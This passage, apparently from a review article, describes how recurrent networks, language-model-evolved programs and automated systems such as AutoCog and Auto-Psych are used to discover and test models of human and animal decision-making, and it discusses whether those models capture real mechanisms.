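| Find what the model's misses have in common and revise it | the researchers | 71.7 |

The two-step model already fitted better than the three original strategies. In all the choices that it missed and Centaur predicted, participants picked the product that the best expert liked, even though the other product had more positive ratings. For example, if experts 1 and 4 like product A and experts 2, 3 and 4 like product B, the two-step strategy picks B, but some participants picked A. Binz and colleagues replaced the strict order of the steps with a weighted average of counting and take-the-best, and the new model fitted about as well as Centaur.

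The researchers got a useful idea from DeepSeek-R1 and used Centaur to find that it could be improved, but they did most of the theorising themselves. They also had to judge whether Centaur's success was relevant, because critics have shown that the model relies heavily on a person's earlier choices and so can predict some choices from habits that have nothing to do with the experts. Here, the missed choices shared a feature of the ratings, which the researchers could use in a theory.

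### Small networks and short programs

In many experiments on learning, an animal or a person chooses repeatedly among the same options, with uncertain rewards. Psychologists usually explain the choices with a few changing quantities, such as the current value of each option, and a rule for updating them. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained networks to find the rule. A recurrent network carries numbers from one choice to the next, and theirs often carried only one to four, few enough for people to plot how each outcome changed them.

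Ji-An and colleagues tested how well these networks and more than 30 models written by researchers predicted the choices of monkeys, rats and mice. A network predicted best in every dataset. In three human tasks, the best networks were larger, with 5 to 20 units, but even those with two to four units beat every researcher-written model with the same number of changing quantities. Some of the improvements were small. The networks also had more freedom to fit the data, since a network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, compared with 2 to 10 for the researchers' models.

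The researchers tested all the models on held-out choices, so the networks' extra parameters gave them no automatic advantage. But the extra parameters meant that the networks needed more data. A network needed 500 to 3,000 choices from each animal before it outperformed the researchers' models, and few human participants make that many. Ji-An and colleagues addressed this by training a large network on many individuals, then training a tiny network to imitate its predictions for one of them. In one task with mice, this reduced the choices needed from 3,000 to 350.

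In standard models, when a choice goes unrewarded, the value of the chosen option falls towards zero. Ji-An and colleagues found that in a network fitted to a monkey's choices, it moved towards the value of the other option instead. Suppose the monkey values option A at 0.2 and option B at 0.4, then tries A and gets nothing. If the value of A moves 30% of the way to its target, the standard rule lowers it to 0.14, but the network's rule raises it to 0.26. The researchers wrote this part of the network's behaviour as a simple rule and added it to a standard model, which then predicted the monkey's choices nearly as well as the network did.

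A language model can also write the rule directly. *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior* (Castro, Tomasev and colleagues, 2025) used one to evolve short computer programs. Each program receives the latest choice and reward, updates its memory, and gives a probability for every option. The computer scores the programs on how well they predict real choices, and the language model modifies the ones that score well. The resulting programs predicted the choices of people, rats and fruit flies better than the best models researchers had written.

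*AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to five datasets and measured how hard the programs were to read. The best programs selected only for accuracy predicted about as well as neural networks, but they were long and repetitive. By a standard measure based on the number of variables and operations, they would take about 13 times as much effort to understand as the researchers' models. In a second stage, the language model simplified them. The simplest versions would take about 59% as much effort as the researchers' models, and 54 of the 58 evolved programs still predicted significantly better than those models.

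Researchers can misinterpret even a readable program. In one task, people chose repeatedly among four options that paid between 1 and 100 points. On first reading, the programs seemed to adjust an option's value a little after each reward, as standard models do. Kasenberg and colleagues then automatically removed or simplified parts of the programs, and found that the latest reward could replace the old value without making the predictions worse. Meanwhile, the values of the unchosen options drifted towards the recent average reward.

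This version makes an odd prediction. If option A gives 90 points and then 50, the earlier 90 still encourages the person to stay with A in the standard model. In the simplified program, the 50 has replaced the 90 in A's value, but the 90 has raised the average towards which the other options' values drift, so the earlier reward should encourage the person to leave A. Kasenberg and colleagues found this pattern in the existing data, but someone first had to read the program closely enough to know what to look for.

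### Choosing the experiments too

These projects mostly started with data that other people had collected. In *Automating the practice of science*, Musslick, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) consider how much of the rest of science could be automated. They argue that a task is easier to automate if good data are available, the computation is feasible, the equipment is simple and people agree about what counts as success. Choosing between theories often fails the last condition, because scientists disagree about how much accuracy to give up for simplicity.

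Machines have already run the whole cycle of experiment and revision in a few fields. A robot called Adam worked out which genes produce certain enzymes in yeast. But Musslick and colleagues point out that such systems choose only among the kinds of experiment and model that people have specified. They also describe simulations in which a system learned more from random experiments than from experiments chosen with the help of its models. This can happen when all the models are wrong in the same way, because a system that tests only the cases where its models disagree will not discover a mistake they share.

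*Closing the Loop to Discover Psychological Theories with an Automated Cognitive Scientist* (Jagadish, Strittmatter et al., 2026) introduces AutoCog, a system that runs the cycle on human participants. People give it a task, a range of possible experiments, a format for models and two starting theories. Language models then design an experiment for which the theories make different predictions, recruit participants online, compare their choices with each theory's simulated choices, and revise or replace the weaker theory.

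Jagadish and colleagues first tested AutoCog on simulated participants whose strategies they knew. It recovered standard strategies such as take-the-best from noise-free choices within five rounds. For some stranger strategies, such as going against the majority of experts, it needed 20 rounds to find theories that behaved similarly. The language models evidently tend to propose ideas that are common in their training data, though enough contrary evidence can overcome this tendency.

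They then used the task from the Centaur case study, with ten experiments and 250 people. AutoCog produced a theory that people weight each expert by the expert's reliability raised to a power that differs from person to person. The table applies this theory to the earlier example, in which experts 1 and 4 like product A and experts 2, 3 and 4 like product B.

| Power | Weights of the four experts | Total for A | Total for B | Works like |
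|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 3 | counting |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.1 | weighting by reliability |
| 10 | 0.35, 0.11, 0.03, 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.14 | take-the-best |

One formula therefore covers all three older strategies. On data from a separate study more than a decade older, the formula's mean squared error was 0.038, compared with 0.054 for the best of the three strategies. The method described in *Generating Computational Cognitive Models* (2025) had already produced a similar model. In each of ten rounds, that method prompts a language model for three cognitive models and reports back how well they fit.

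In another run, experts gave ratings on a longer scale rather than yes or no. AutoCog proposed that an extra point matters less when a rating is already high. Jagadish and colleagues registered predictions from this theory and tested them on new participants. For example, people might choose between a product rated 1, 4, 2 and 2 and one rated 0, 5, 2 and 2. On such problems, they chose the product with the advantage at the low end of the scale 58% of the time, significantly more than half. The theory also predicted that the same differences would matter less higher up the scale. People did choose the predicted option less often there, but the drop was only from 77.4% to 74.5%, and its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

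Diminishing sensitivity is an old idea. Bernoulli's expected utility and prospect theory both assume it, and Jagadish and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance to prospect theory. They found that diminishing sensitivity also applies to ratings by experts.

AutoCog finished with two theories, this one and another, whose errors were equal at 0.018, and the researchers chose between them. In the other theory, people treat a rating as good if it reaches some threshold and ignore any difference beyond that. The researchers rejected the threshold theory because it predicted a nearly even split for 54% of the pairs of products, compared with 20% for the diminishing-sensitivity theory. Their follow-up study compared the chosen theory with the three older strategies but not with the threshold theory. Someone who counted any rating of at least 1 as good would also prefer the product rated 1, 4, 2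 and 2, so the evidence for diminishing sensitivity is less decisive than it looks.

A similar system, Auto-Psych, has run chains of experiments with people in three areas of psychology, starting from leading models in each. *Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) compares it to automated research on machine learning, which relies on small training runs much as Auto-Psych relies on cheap online experiments.

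### A mechanism or a neater summary

A short program that predicts behaviour may describe what happens in someone's head or only summarise the results, and reading the program doesn't settle which. Binz and colleagues concluded that people in the expert task combine two simple heuristics instead of adding up weighted ratings. AutoCog's theory is that people do add up weighted ratings, using weights of their own, yet Jagadish and colleagues call the two models analogous.

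Take-the-best gives the same answers as adding up four experts' ratings with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, because each expert then outweighs all the less reliable ones together. Averaging these weights with the equal weights used in counting gives another set of weights, so the same formula can express two different accounts of what people are doing. More choices of the same kind may not show which account is right.

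Lueckmann, Jain and Januszewski (2026), in *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity*, tested whether programs written by a language model find the true mechanism when the researchers already know it. They used a simulated young zebrafish that swims and turns in response to moving stripes, and they knew every connection in its 36-unit circuit. The language model wrote programs to predict the units' activity, and the researchers kept improving the programs with a search much like the one Castro and colleagues used.

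The best program's error was almost ten times smaller than that of standard forecasting methods on held-out data from the three movement patterns used in training. It did much worse on a fourth pattern. The program largely left out the pathway that carries visual signals into the middle of the circuit, and included connections that the real circuit doesn't have, which let it rely on the units' recent activity instead.

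Lueckmann and colleagues then gave the search information on which connections existed, but not on how strong they were or whether they excited or inhibited other units. The new program predicted the fourth pattern far better and correctly identified which connections were excitatory and which inhibitory. Its error in reconstructing the connections was more than 30 times smaller.

They also found that a true model can predict badly if it lacks an important input. When they gave the real circuit no visual signal, its activity died away, and it predicted worse than a simple average of recent activity.

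The simulated circuit is small, and the researchers could record all of it without noise, so finding mechanisms in a real brain should be harder. Psychologists also have no wiring diagram for values or beliefs. But they can still do the other part of this test, which is to check programs under conditions different from those that produced the data. Kasenberg and colleagues recommend this, and warn that their programs are not guaranteed to match the brain's real mechanisms.

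In the expert task, for instance, psychologists could hide the ratings until participants click on them. People who use take-the-best could stop at the first expert who prefers one product, while people who add up all the ratings would usually keep going. The psychologists could also give participants less time and see whether they skip the less reliable experts or make more random choices.

Interventions on the brain could test some programs more directly. In one of Kasenberg and colleagues' datasets, monkeys chose among three pictures, and the experimenters occasionally swapped one for a new picture. Earlier models gave a new picture a bonus and treated that bonus like any other expected reward. Most of the evolved programs tracked novelty separately from reward. If monkeys do the same, disturbing the right part of the brain should change their interest in new pictures without changing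 how they learn about rewards. If every disturbance that affected one also affected the other, the separate novelty score might be only a convenient way to predict what monkeys choose.
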